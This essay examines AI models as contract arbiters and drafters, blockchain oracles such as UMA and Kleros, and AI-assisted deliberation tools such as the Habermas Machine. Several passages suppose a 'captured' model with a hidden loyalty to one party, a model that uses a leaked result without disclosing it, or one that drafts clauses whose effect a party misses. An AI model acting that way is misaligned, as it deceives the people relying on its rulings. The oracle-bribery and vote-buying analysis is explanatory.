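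A draw also limits the damage from one captured model. If the builder is sure that the owner controls exactly one of the five models but does not know which, that model has a 20% chance of deciding his case. This is below the 26% limit, so at 70% confidence he should prefer the draw to a coin toss.

It is less obvious that he should prefer a majority vote of all five. Suppose the captured model always rules for the owner, and each honest model is equally likely to rule either way. If one model is drawn by lot, the owner wins 60% of the time. If all five vote and the honest models vote independently, the owner wins 69% of the time, because the captured model decides the case whenever the other four split evenly. The panel's figure would be lower in practice because models tend to agree, even in their errors.

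Choosing a model by lot does not correct a disposition that all the models share. If one of ChatGPT 5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8 had been drawn at random for each of the 99 complaints against Lemon, customers would have won about seven on average. Samaha makes the same point about courts, where both the lottery and the choice of who is in the pool need a justification.

A varied pool creates the opposite problem. Hasday (2000) complained in *Ending the Reign of Slot Machine Justice* that winning a US federal appeal depends too much on which three judges the court draws. A builder who loses could run the other four models, find that three of them would have ruled for him, and feel that his case also depended too much on the draw.

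Samaha's defence of random assignment does not carry over well to AI. Part of his argument is that excellent judges are scarce, so a lottery shares them fairly among litigants. But any number of parties can use the best model at the same time. If the builder and the owner know which model is the most accurate, and neither fears capture or tailoring, they should use it. Random assignment also makes it harder to shop for a friendly judge, and that argument does apply to models.

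The parties therefore want the arbiters in the pool to come from different makers, so that one actor cannot easily corrupt them all, but still to rule alike on the same test cases. Writing the burden of proof into the contract should bring the arbiters' rulings closer together.

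## Blockchain oracles and token-holder votes

Even if the draw is fair, when the arbiter awards the builder $60,000 that the owner has withheld, the builder may still have to go to court to collect it. A smart contract, a program that runs on a blockchain, avoids this problem. The owner deposits the money before work begins, and the program pays it to whichever side wins.

The program cannot find out who won. A blockchain is a shared record kept by many computers, which stay in agreement by running the same programs and getting the same results. Kota (2026) explains in *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* that if each computer looked up a fact online separately, they could get different answers at different times and no longer agree. Somebody therefore has to put the fact on the record first, through a mechanism called an oracle.

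Once the record contains "the builder caused the delay", every computer can check that the program paid the owner, but none checks whether the builder did cause the delay. Tamper-proof execution guarantees only that the payment follows from the input, so a false input leads to a wrong payment. Kota cites 41 attacks in 2022 in which people manipulated oracles, costing blockchain financial services more than $400 million.

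### How UMA settles a question

UMA is an oracle that answers questions written in ordinary language. Its best-known customer is Polymarket, a site where people bet on events by buying shares that pay $1 if they are right and nothing if they are wrong. The documentation from UMA and Polymarket describes the process like this:

1. Polymarket sends UMA a question and its rules when betting opens.
2. After the event, somebody proposes an answer and puts down a bond, typically $750.
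3. Anyone who disagrees has two hours to dispute the answer by putting down an equal bond. If nobody does, the answer stands, and the proposer gets the bond back with a reward.
4. After a dispute, somebody proposes an answer again. If nobody disputes the second proposal, it stands.
5. A second dispute leads to one or two days of debate on the chat service Discord, and then to a vote among people who have staked UMA tokens, meaning that they have locked them up as a deposit.
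6. The voters spend 24 hours submitting secret votes and another 24 hours revealing them. An answer wins if it gets at least 65% of the staked tokens.
7. Voters who chose another answer, or did not vote, lose some of their tokens to the majority.

UMA calls this oracle optimistic because it accepts an answer unless someone objects. If the owner proposed "the builder caused the delay" while the builder was on a long flight, the builder could lose without anyone checking the site diary. Parties using such an oracle for a contract would want a challenge period of weeks.

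Nechepurenko (2026), in *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I*, counted 159,447 proposals on Polymarket and only 1,604 disputes, or about 1%. But most of these questions were probably easy ones, such as who won a football match, whereas the builder and the owner would be asking only because they already disagree. An undisputed answer may also be wrong, because someone with $20 at stake has little reason to risk $750 to correct it.

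### Kleros draws a jury

Kleros asks a small jury to vote instead of every token holder. People who want to serve stake Kleros's own token, and a program draws jurors at random, favoring those who have staked more. The jurors read the file and vote. Those who voted with the majority share the fees and take some tokens from those who did not. Researchers also gave AI models the Kleros cases against Lemon.

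The losing side can pay to appeal to a jury about twice as large, so a case that starts with three jurors would go to seven, then 15. The final result determines which of the earlier jurors earn a reward, so a juror in the first round has to consider how a larger jury would rule.

Appeals make it harder for a minority to control the outcome of a case. Suppose one person controls part of the stake and always votes for the owner. The table gives the chance that this person's votes form a majority of the jury.

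| Share of the stake | 3 jurors | 7 jurors | 15 jurors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | 3% | 0.4% |
| 40% | 35% | 29% | 21% |
| 60% | 65% | 71% | 79% |

Someone with 60% of the stake does better on appeal. So does a mistaken reading of the contract that most of the jurors share.

### Paid to predict the majority

Both systems pay voters for agreeing with one another, because neither has a record of the correct answers to check votes against. The economist Thomas Schelling observed that people who have to coordinate without talking tend to choose whatever stands out, which is now called a focal point or Schelling point. If the question is who won an election, the true answer stands out, so each voter expects the others to report it and reports it too.

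The truth may not stand out if the question is unclear. Suppose a voter is 90% sure that the worker shortage did not cause the delay, but thinks there is a 70% chance that most voters will say it did. She earns $10 if she votes with the majority and loses $10 if she does not, so her own opinion of the case matters only as a clue to other people's opinions. She can expect to lose $4 if she votes for her own reading and to gain $4 if she votes against it.

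*SoK* (2025), a survey of research on blockchain prediction markets, notes that economists call this a Keynesian beauty contest. The problem also occurs in practice. DL News saw a screenshot in which a UMA voter admitted voting against the answer they believed was right, and several people told the outlet that the penalties encourage this.

UMA keeps votes secret until everyone has voted, to stop lazy voters from copying others and dishonest ones from coordinating. But voters can still read the debate on Discord beforehand. Polymarket Guide's *Whitelist Address Standards* (2025) warns that voters may feel inclined to side with UMA's chief executive when he joins a debate. A voter who only wants to predict how others will vote can learn a lot from his position.

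Asking people to predict one another has some merit. The meaning of a word depends on how people use it, so a voter who predicts how most people would read "caused" is doing part of an arbiter's job. But voters in these systems have to predict how other token holders will vote. Token holders are a small group with their own habits and bets, and the builder and the owner never agreed to use words the way token holders expect one another to use them.

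### What it costs to buy a ruling

UMA is secure only if corrupting the vote costs more than the attacker can gain from it. Staked tokens take a week to withdraw. If an attacker forced through a false answer, the token's price should collapse during that week, leaving the attacker with nearly worthless tokens.

Suppose voters have staked 20 million tokens worth $1 each. An attacker needs 65% of them, or 13 million, which cost $13 million. Before the vote, the attacker also buys 10 million shares in the false answer at 10 cents each, for $1 million. The false answer wins and the shares pay out $10 million, a profit of $9 million. If the token price then falls by 60%, the attacker loses $7.8 million on the tokens and earns $1.2 million overall. If it falls by 90%, the attacker loses $11.7 million on the tokens and $2.7 million overall.

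Nothing keeps the token's value in proportion to the bets, so more money can flow into a market while the token stays cheap. *SoK* adds that a successful attack could lower the token's price, making the next attack cheaper.

The condition is least likely to hold in cases like the builder's. The price falls only if people can see that the vote was false, so the penalty protects against obvious lies, which the parties could have detected themselves. If "caused" has two reasonable readings, a bought vote for the owner looks the same as an honest one. Nobody sells, and the attacker can withdraw the tokens a week later, when they are still worth the old price.

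An attacker may not need to buy tokens and could instead use a cheaper method that Buterin described in 2015. Suppose voters earn $10 for voting with the majority and nothing otherwise. A briber promises $11 to everyone who votes for the owner, payable only if the builder wins. A vote for the owner now earns $10 if the owner wins and $11 if the builder wins, while a vote for the builder earns nothing in the first case and $10 in the second. Every voter does better by voting for the owner, and if they all do, the owner wins and the briber pays nothing. The voters have to believe the promise, but the briber can lock the money in a smart contract to convince them.

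### Was it a suit?

In 2025, Polymarket ran a betting market on whether Volodymyr Zelensky would wear a suit. According to Protos' *Polymarket suitgate*, "Yes" would win if he was "photographed or videotaped wearing a suit" between 22 May and 30 June. He then went to a NATO summit in a dark jacket and trousers. The BBC called the outfit a black suit, but others disagreed because it had an unusual cut and he wore no tie.

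Nobody disputed what he had worn, since the photographs were everywhere. Hart would have placed the outfit in the penumbra of the word "suit".

UMA's voters considered the question three times. Polymarket Guide's *Market Resolution and Response* reports that holders of about 93% of the voting tokens rejected "Yes" each time. The first two votes resulted in "No Suit Yet", because the period had not ended or the question was still open, and the last resulted in "No". The market closed on 8 July after $242 million of trading.

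It is hard to say what the 93% majority measures, because the count was of tokens rather than people, and each vote may have been a prediction of how others would vote rather than an opinion. Bankless notes that an identical question had resolved to "No" in May, although Zelensky had worn a similar black outfit. Following that ruling was reasonable, since consistency lets people know what they are betting on. It was also the safest vote for anyone who thought the ruling was wrong, because everyone else knew about it too.

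The Defiant's *Polymarket Controversy Heats Up After the Zelenskyy Suit Market Resolves* reports that over 57% of the trading, or about $138 million, took place in the last six days, after the market should have been settled. What Zelensky wore in June could no longer change, so people were betting on how the voters would rule.

Some losing bettors accused UMA of manipulation, which its co-founder Hart Lambur denied. The public record included every vote but could not settle the matter, because honest voters who thought the jacket was too casual, nervous voters who followed the precedent and corrupt voters who had bet on "No" would all have voted the same way.

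Polymarket can clarify a question after betting has begun. It says a clarification cannot change the question's fundamental intent, but somebody has to decide what that intent was. Nechepurenko found 1,549 such clarifications. Most came before anyone had proposed an answer, which makes it less likely that Polymarket wrote them to help or defeat a particular proposal. Still, bettors who bought their shares earlier had accepted the old wording and Polymarket's power to clarify it, but had not agreed on how Polymarket should fill any gaps.

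The same kind of dispute came up again in 2026. *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree* (Dina, 2026) describes a question that required a "permanent" end to hostilities between the US and Iran. The two countries announced an interim agreement, and bettors disagreed about whether it counted.

### A minerals deal that nobody had signed

In March 2025, token holders wrongly decided a fairly clear Polymarket question about whether Ukraine would agree to Donald Trump's proposed minerals deal before April. Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Polymarket suffers governance attack as whale manipulates Ukraine bet resolution; refuses refunds* reports that no agreement had been reached, but the $7 million market resolved to "Yes" after a large token holder voted for that outcome.

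*Polymarket Suffers UMA Governance Attack After Rouge Actor Becomes Top-5 Token Staker* identifies the holder as an account with about 1.3 million tokens, which made it one of the five largest. The attack, if it was one, does not seem to have earned anybody much money. The account probably could not have won alone. By the later count in *SoK*, the five largest wallets together controlled 45.6% of the votes, well below the 65% an answer needs, so other voters must have joined in. They may have agreed with the large holder, or expected everyone else to follow it and wanted to avoid the penalty.

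Polymarket admitted that the result was unexpected and that the market had resolved too soon. It denied that this was a "market failure" that would justify refunds, according to Cryptonewz (2025).

Later investigations found that voting power was still concentrated. Outlook Money's *How Nine Crypto Wallets Influence Billion-Dollar Polymarket Disputes* cites a Bloomberg analysis which found that nine wallets cast about half of all votes on Polymarket disputes over three years. Chepkova's *Polymarket’s Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions* (2026) reports the Wall Street Journal's finding that in about one dispute in five, at least one voter had bet on the answer. The true share could be higher, since a voter can bet from a wallet that nobody has linked to them.

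An arbitrator who had bet on the owner would have to disclose it, and the builder could have her removed. UMA's voters are anonymous, and many of them bet. One prominent voter defended this to the Journal by saying that the choice was between "traders with a conflict of interest, or morons with no conflict of interest". People with money at stake do study the rules closely, but informed people without a bet evidently exist too. Polymarket's competitor Kalshi has its own staff settle questions, with a committee for ambiguous ones, although this requires customers to trust Kalshi.

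Journalists could find these conflicts only because the blockchain makes the votes and bets public, and nobody could do the same for private arbitrators. But the losing bettors learned about the conflicts long after the program had paid the winners.

### What UMA and Polymarket have changed

In August 2025 UMA's token holders approved a new contract that lets Polymarket restrict who may propose answers. Only accounts with a record of accurate proposals qualify, but anyone can still dispute an answer. UMA's *Managed Proposers Update* (2025) reports that incorrect proposals fell by 59% and disputes by 68% in the first month. There were 177 approved accounts by November.

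UMA's developer, Risk Labs, also runs an automated system that flags doubtful proposals. UMA says its staff can then extend the challenge period for as long as they need, so a question about a war can get more time than one about a tennis match.

These changes should prevent careless answers, and the first-month figures suggest that they do, but the changes do not affect who votes once a question reaches the token holders. Disputes have become more common again as betting has grown. Chepkova reports that more than 1,150 markets had gone to arbitration in 2026 by mid-May, more than in all of 2025. *Prediction markets are unreliable truth machines* (Vigna, 2026) covers a July lawsuit alleging that the process is open to manipulation.

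The changes also give more control to the companies involved. OpenZeppelin's *UMA OOReporter Audit* describes administrative powers over bonds, challenge periods, approved proposers and settlement. This may well be an improvement, since a company can at least be sued for a bad decision. But a builder who chose the blockchain to avoid trusting a company has reason to find out who holds such powers over his contract.

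### Would a language model have voted the same way?

Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*, compared language models' rulings with UMA's results. Of the 558 disputed Polymarket questions they found, 259 had a final answer. They gave each of these to five models that could search the web, told the models to apply Polymarket's rules, and took the majority answer from each model's three runs as its ruling.

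| Model | Agreed with UMA's result | Fully stable over three runs |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 89.6% | 87.6% |
| Qwen Max | 89.2% | 96.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.0% | 95.8% |
| GPT-4o | 78.4% | 64.1% |
| GPT-4o search preview | 71.4% | 86.1% |

The models date from 2024 and 2025. The first three are too close to rank, because with 259 questions each percentage has a margin of error of about four points. The search version of GPT-4o was much steadier than plain GPT-4o but agreed with UMA less often.

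Wen and colleagues treat UMA's result as the correct answer, but the minerals market shows that it can be wrong. A model that followed the rules in that market would have lost a point for disagreeing with UMA. Suppose UMA is right on 95% of disputed yes-or-no questions and a model agrees with it on 90%. If the model disagrees on every question that UMA got wrong, it is right 95% of the time. If it makes all of UMA's mistakes as well as its own, it is right 85% of the time. The agreement rate is the same in both cases. A question like the one about the suit may also have no correct answer.

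Many of the 259 questions may also have been easy. Wen and colleagues included any question that somebody had disputed at least once, and they describe the typical sequence as a proposal, a dispute, a second proposal and a result. Polymarket settles such a case without a vote, because nobody disputed the second proposal. A careless first proposal that somebody quickly corrected would fit this pattern. The study does not separately report how often the models agreed with actual token votes, and that rate could be quite different from 90%. It also does not report how many of the questions ended in "No", so a reader cannot tell how well a model would have done by always answering "No".

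Later information may also have helped the models. Wen and colleagues told them to use only what was available before UMA's decision, but a model that searches the web today can easily open an article that reports the result. Telling the model to ignore the article does little to prevent it from using the result, and the model might not mention the article in its explanation, just as models often fail to mention hints. A search tool that blocks later pages is safer. Kota used one in a similar experiment, though it allowed pages published up to a day after the question was settled, which could include news of the settlement.

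Even a strict date limit would not exclude the betting odds. During the final days of the suit market, "Yes" shares never cost more than 20 cents. A model that read these prices could predict the vote without considering what a suit is. To test whether a model can apply a rule, a researcher should remove the odds, the voters' debate and any report of earlier votes, unless the rule makes precedent relevant.

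Wen and colleagues also asked four models to predict from the rules alone which questions would be disputed. Half of the test questions had been disputed, so guessing would be right 50% of the time, and the best model was right 57% of the time. The researchers conclude that disputes come mainly from events rather than unclear wording. That seems partly right, but the two causes are hard to separate, since the word "suit" was clear enough until Zelensky wore an outfit that was close to one. The builder and the owner should not expect a model, at least not one of these, to find every gap in their contract before they sign.

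### Language models inside the oracle

Some developers want models to give the initial answer. Kota reports that UMA's experimental OOTruthBot answers about 90% of questions correctly and costs half a cent per question. Chainlink, another oracle company, got 99.7% accuracy from a single model on sports questions, but only 84% to 85% on politics and cryptocurrency.

GenLayer is a blockchain whose programs can include instructions in plain language. Its validators, the computers that confirm results, each use a language model. One validator proposes a result and the others vote on whether to accept it. An appeal brings in more validators. The program's author can have the other validators work out their own answers and compare them with the proposed one, or only check the proposed answer against some criteria.

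That choice would matter a great deal to the builder. If the other validators only check whether a ruling is reasonable, they could accept a ruling for either side in a close case, so the validator who happened to propose the ruling would decide the case.

Kota tested two ways of combining models on 1,189 questions that Kalshi had already settled. GPT-5 Nano, DeepSeek V3 and Llama 3.3 70B all received the same search results. When they answered separately and Kota weighted their votes by confidence, the combined answer was right 83.4% of the time, one percentage point better than DeepSeek alone. When they could read one another's answers and revise their own, accuracy fell to about 76%, below that of the worst single model, because models with correct answers switched to wrong answers that other models had given confidently.

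Validators should therefore commit to their answers before they see anyone else's, as UMA's voters do. Their answers would still not be independent. The three models' errors had correlations of 0.53 to 0.69, so their three votes are worth about 1.3 to 1.5 independent ones. If the network rewards validators for matching the majority, each operator also has a reason to run whatever model the others run.

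Agreement among the models was more useful for identifying which questions they were likely to get right. On the 47% of questions where they were unanimous and confident, they were right 97.9% of the time. The overall score implies that they were right on only about 71% of the rest. For comparison, always answering "No" would have been right on 59% of the full set. Kota suggests sending the remaining questions to humans, and the builder's case would probably be one of them.

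### What the builder would gain from a blockchain

If the builder wins, the program pays him without a court or the owner's cooperation. This is most useful to people like Lemon's customers, for whom a lawsuit over $60 makes no sense, or to two firms in countries whose courts do not enforce each other's judgments. The owner has to lock up the $60,000 for the whole project, which is a burden for a business that needs the cash.

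A blockchain also provides a record that neither side can quietly change. The parties can store cryptographic fingerprints of the model, the instructions and their submissions on it, and later prove what they agreed and when. They should publish only these fingerprints, because putting the full documents on a public blockchain would let anyone read the site diary.

An operator can permanently record a false ruling on a blockchain. The record does not show whether the site diary is genuine, whether the model has a hidden loyalty, or whether "caused" means what the arbiter took it to mean. It also does not prove that the agreed model wrote the ruling, unless someone supplies a proof of the run or the parties can repeat it.

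Automatic payment can also make mistakes harder to undo. The Quebec court could annul an award based on invented cases and send the parties to a new arbitrator. A court could still order the owner to return money that a program had paid out, but it would have to find the owner, who might have spent it. The parties could have the program wait 30 days before it pays, so that the loser has time to rerun the case or go to court. The wait would make payment slower, and the parties would have to agree on who could stop the payment.

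## What AI-assisted deliberation shows

The builder and the owner would have much less to fear from an arbiter if they had agreed in advance what happens when both cause a delay. Researchers have tested whether AI can help people who disagree write a statement they all accept. The best-known system is Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine. Its designers named it after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, whom they credit with the idea that rational people who deliberate under ideal conditions will reach agreement.

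### How the Habermas Machine writes a statement

The machine works like a mediator who meets each person privately and then proposes something to the group. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested it on groups of about five people, with questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. A round on one question took about 15 minutes:

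1. Each person privately writes an opinion of 10 to 200 words, usually with reasons.
2. A language model takes all the opinions and drafts 16 possible group statements.
3. A second, smaller model predicts how each person would rank the 16 drafts, based on what that person wrote.
4. A program combines the predicted rankings, as in an election where everyone has one vote, and picks a winner.
5. The machine repeats steps 2 to 4 to produce a few winning statements, and the participants rank these themselves.
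6. Each person privately criticises the statement that came top.
7. The machine uses the criticisms to write revised statements, and the participants rank those too.
8. The participants choose between the best original statement and the best revised one.

The program counts votes by the Schulze method, which compares the drafts two at a time. Near-copies of a draft do not split its vote, so a popular draft is not at a disadvantage if the first model writes several versions of it. The designers trained the first model on statements that earlier participants had rated highly and the second on earlier participants' rankings, so both models favor statements that people are likely to endorse.

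### Results from 5,734 people

The study involved 5,734 people in the UK, including those whose answers trained the models. For the comparison with human mediators, the researchers formed 75 groups and picked one member of each at random to mediate. The mediators received instructions, and they earned a bonus whenever the group preferred their statement. Participants preferred the AI's statement 56% of the time and the human's 44%.

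The human mediators were motivated amateurs, and a professional might have done better than both them and the AI. The comparison covered only first drafts, because these groups had no round of criticism. The AI's statements were longer, at 126 words against 105, but participants' endorsement of them was still stronger when the researchers controlled for length. So the AI wrote a somewhat more acceptable first draft than the amateurs did, and it took seconds instead of minutes.

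Another 155 people, who had not been in the groups, judged the AI's statements clearer and more informative than the human ones. Their ratings of the two did not differ significantly on whether the statements summarised the opinions fairly or included the minority's view. The paper's summary still lists perceived fairness among the AI's advantages, apparently because these raters thought the human statements sounded more like one writer's own opinion.

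The round of criticism helped. In the three main experiments, participants chose the revised statement over the original 64% to 68% of the time. They might have preferred it only because they had worked on it, so the researchers had 245 more people write criticisms and then rank statements the machine wrote using those criticisms alongside statements it wrote without them. People ranked the statements that used their criticisms higher.

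Groups were also less divided afterwards. The researchers measured agreement as the gap between the two camps, so a group that splits 80% to 20% scores 60 points. The score rose by about eight points on average, and in one experiment the share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. Agreement did not change among 372 people who only read and rated one another's opinions. The effect may come from mediation in general, since views converged similarly in rounds where the human mediator's statement won. In a later online assembly of 200 people chosen to represent the UK population, agreement rose again, but views on Brexit did not change.

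The machine's group statements reflected minority opinions at least in proportion to the minority's size. The researchers placed each text on a scale between agreeing and disagreeing with the question, then estimated how much the minority's opinions had influenced the group statement. Minorities made up 29% of their groups on average. Their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 in the revised ones, so their criticisms had an effect. People's own views still moved more often towards the majority, which grew in 29% to 32% of rounds, while the minority grew in 20% to 26%.

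### Endorsing a statement is easier than losing a case

The high endorsement rates in these experiments are weak evidence that a losing party would accept an AI's decision, because no participant had to give anything up. Someone who disliked a group statement could give it a low rating, while a builder who dislikes an arbiter's ruling still owes $60,000.

In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, the machine's designers, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), discuss how people might use it but report no new trial. They describe its statements as proposals for people to revise, approve or reject, and say that the machine "is not intended to produce binding policies on its own". They leave open whether people would take part in good faith if the political stakes were real, and warn that someone could misstate their opinion to sway the result in their favor.

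A model trained to win endorsement would make a poor arbiter. Suppose the drawings were late, the builder's whole crew was waiting, and the owner rejects any statement that makes it bear the full $60,000. The statement that both sides dislike least might have the builder bear $15,000. A mediator could reasonably propose that as a settlement, but under the agreed principle the builder owes nothing, and the owner would have gained $15,000 by refusing to accept the full amount.

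The builder can refuse to sign a clause that a model drafts, just as he could refuse a mediator's proposal. But a captured model might use wording whose effect he misses. He can guard against this by showing the draft to his lawyer or another company's model before he signs.

### Should deliberation aim at agreement?

In *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*, Volpe accepts that AI can benefit deliberation but questions what kind of agreement a consensus generator produces. According to Zaghouani's summary of the argument in *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), Habermas did not hold that people should organise deliberation around reaching consensus. A machine that optimises for consensus may therefore conflict with people's freedom to work out their views by talking to one another.

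Palomo Hernández, in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, argues that the design builds in a narrow idea of democracy. It puts too much weight on agreement, has people take part alone and in private, and reduces their role to writing opinions and rating texts. Participants also do not set the agenda, since a language model generated the questions in the experiments and the designers removed those likely to provoke offensive comments. Oleart and Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Why AI Technosolutionism Harms Democracy and Deliberation*, extend the criticism to the wider enthusiasm for using AI to improve deliberation.

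The designers reply that common ground need not mean a shared opinion. People can accept something for the purposes of a conversation without believing it, and a group statement can record that "The group agrees on X, but disagrees on Y". People may also endorse a statement because they think the process was fair. The 2026 paper suggests that privacy may make people more candid, since nobody else in the group can judge them, though it concedes that they lose the chance to build trust face to face.

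This is a good reply to the charge that the machine must hide disagreement, and the extra weight the machine gave to minorities supports that reply. But the machine still picks the statement it predicts people will rank highest, so a statement that names a disagreement wins only if people are predicted to prefer it. The 2026 paper warns that optimising for endorsement in very large groups might produce short, bland statements. In a contract, this is a serious problem even when there are only two parties. "Whoever causes a delay pays for it" would have scored very well with the builder and the owner, who both endorsed it and then disagreed about what it meant.

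Zaghouani proposes a different target, in which every statement would include a line listing the conflicts it leaves unresolved, participants could challenge any clause that misrepresents them, and people would have to ratify the result. The system would also trace each clause to the contributions behind it, partly by removing a contribution and generating the clause again. If removing the builder's objection leaves the clause unchanged, the objection probably had no influence on it. The proposal is a design with a test plan, so nobody yet knows how well it would work.

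*HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer system in which people are further removed from the discussion. An AI agent interviews its user, stores what it learns, and then writes opinions and ranks statements while the user is away. By May 2026 the public platform had hosted 140 deliberations among 159 agents. Opinions that agents wrote on their own were more alike than those based on an interview about the topic (average similarity scores of 0.745 and 0.649). The comparison is rough because only 33 opinions came from such interviews, but in one deliberation 36 of 54 opinions written without the user began with the same phrase. The agents may have been giving the model's usual view where they knew too little about the user's. If the builder and the owner each sent an agent to negotiate the delay clause, the two agents might agree quickly because they ran on similar models.

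Low and colleagues also compared ten ways of producing a group statement. None was best at both representing the participants and giving a policymaker something to act on.

### Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders

Most participants in the Habermas Machine experiments were strangers discussing public policy. For *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground*, Konya, Thorburn and colleagues (2025) worked with people on opposite sides of a war. From April to July 2024, more than 100 peacebuilders took part in online dialogues, first in separate groups of Israeli Jews, Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza, and Palestinian citizens of Israel. About 120 people from all three groups then joined a final dialogue.

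Participants anonymously wrote statements and voted on one another's. One of the two methods for finding promising statements scored each by its support in the group that liked it least. A statement with 95% support in one group and 40% in another would score 40, while one with 70% and 65% would score 65. This kept the larger group from outvoting the smaller ones. A GPT-4 model condensed the best statements into a short list, and reviewers from both sides checked the wording. All participants then voted on the list, with no AI involved in the count, so they could still reject a biased summary.

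Five demands to world leaders each won at least 90% support in every group, led by "An immediate ceasefire and release of all hostages". Five messages to people in the region each won at least 84%, and all but one, a call to end the occupation and the expansion of settlements, won at least 92%.

The participants were peacebuilders who volunteered for the dialogues, so the result is weak evidence about Israelis and Palestinians in general. The study also had no comparison group, so we can't tell how much of the agreement was due to AI. The AI most clearly helped by saving time. Konya and colleagues say it condensed the statements in a few hours, while negotiating such a text can take months.

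People drew the most useful distinction themselves. The Israeli Jewish group had listed "justification" of the attack of 7 October 2023 as something it would not accept from the other side. When a small group of Israeli and Palestinian organisers reviewed the list, some worried that this would stop anyone from explaining why the attack happened. The organisers agreed that justifying the attack meant calling it morally right, while explaining it meant describing its causes. Both sides could then use "justification" in the same way in the joint dialogue.

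Konya and colleagues also warn that people agree more easily on abstract or bland statements than on specific ones. For example, their participants gave at least 90% support to recognising both sides' trauma, but that does not specify what a government would have to do.

### Drafting a clause for a delay that both sides caused

The studies support using AI to help write a shared principle. Models can quickly produce acceptable drafts, and criticism from the people concerned improves those drafts. The evidence is indirect, because Tessler and colleagues tested the machine on public policy and mention contracts only as a possible use.

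Suppose a model offers the builder and the owner four drafts of a rule for delays that both of them caused, and they rank the drafts like this:

| Draft | Builder's ranking | Owner's ranking |
|---|---|---|
| The two sides share the losses fairly | 2 | 2 |
| Each side bears half of the combined losses | 1 | 4 |
| The arbiter divides the combined losses by fault | 4 | 1 |
| Each side bears its own losses | 3 | 3 |

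With only two voters, one draft beats another only if both prefer it. "Fairly" beats "its own losses", and the Schulze method leaves "fairly" tied with the other two drafts. If the parties break the tie by how satisfied the less satisfied side is, as the peacebuilders' score would, "fairly" wins. It is the worst of the four drafts for an arbiter because it gives no rule for dividing the money.

The parties should therefore discard any draft without such a rule before they rank the rest. Once they discard the "fairly" draft, both sides rank "each side bears its own losses" second, and each of the other drafts is one side's last choice.

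Then they criticise it. The builder objects that he may send his crew to another job if he hears that the drawings will be late, and he does not want that to count as his failure. The owner objects that if its drawings are one day late, the builder should not escape paying for the rest of a three-week delay. The model might revise the clause to read:

> The parties count delay day by day. If only one side's failure would have delayed completion that day, that side pays the other's losses for the day. If each side's failure would have delayed completion on its own, each side bears its own losses for the day. If the owner had told the builder that drawings would be late, sending workers elsewhere while they are late does not count as a failure by the builder.

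Under this clause, if the drawings were three weeks late and the crew was missing for the same three weeks for the builder's own reasons, whoever lost the $60,000 bears the loss. If the crew was missing only in the third week and the builder lost $20,000 each week, the owner pays the builder $40,000 for the first two weeks, when the owner alone caused the delay, and the builder bears the remaining $20,000. If the owner had suffered the losses instead, it would bear all $60,000, because the builder was never the sole cause of the delay.

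The parties can next ask the model for cases that the clause does not settle, such as a day when the drawings were slightly late and the crew slightly short. The clause does not cover that day because the project could have absorbed either problem alone, but not both. The parties could add that they will treat such a day as caused by both sides, then rule separately on invented cases to see whether they read the new text the same way.

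A model will probably miss some gaps, as the study of Polymarket disputes suggested. The organisers of the peace dialogues found the problem with "justification" by reading the text as the other side would. The builder and the owner should each read their clause as the other would.

### Who would agree to take part?

People may refuse AI's help before they have tried it. For *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025) surveyed 1,850 people chosen to represent Germany's adult population. Each person read about six tasks in organising a public discussion, drawn from a list of 12 that included summarising, translating and checking facts. They randomly assigned three tasks to AI and three to humans, then asked how interested the person would be in joining the discussion and how good they thought it would be.

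When AI did the task, respondents' interest in joining was 0.30 points lower and the quality they expected was 0.29 points lower, with average scores of about 4. These effects are fairly small, about 15% and 22% of a standard deviation, and are consistent with the lower fairness ratings people give to AI judges. People who saw large benefits and few risks in AI showed little or no reluctance. Respondents were especially wary of AI that summarises opinions and organises arguments, which is close to what the Habermas Machine does, but they rated AI fact-checkers about as highly as human ones.

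The British participants had been happy with the AI's statements. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch suggest that the results differ because the Germans read about the AI but never used it. The British participants had also agreed to take part, so the most sceptical people may have stayed away.

The builder would be in the same position as the German respondents, because he has to decide before seeing what the model can do. If he refuses, the owner can still use a model to prepare its own proposals, and the builder can have his lawyer answer them. The clause they sign will bind both in the same way, whoever drafted it.
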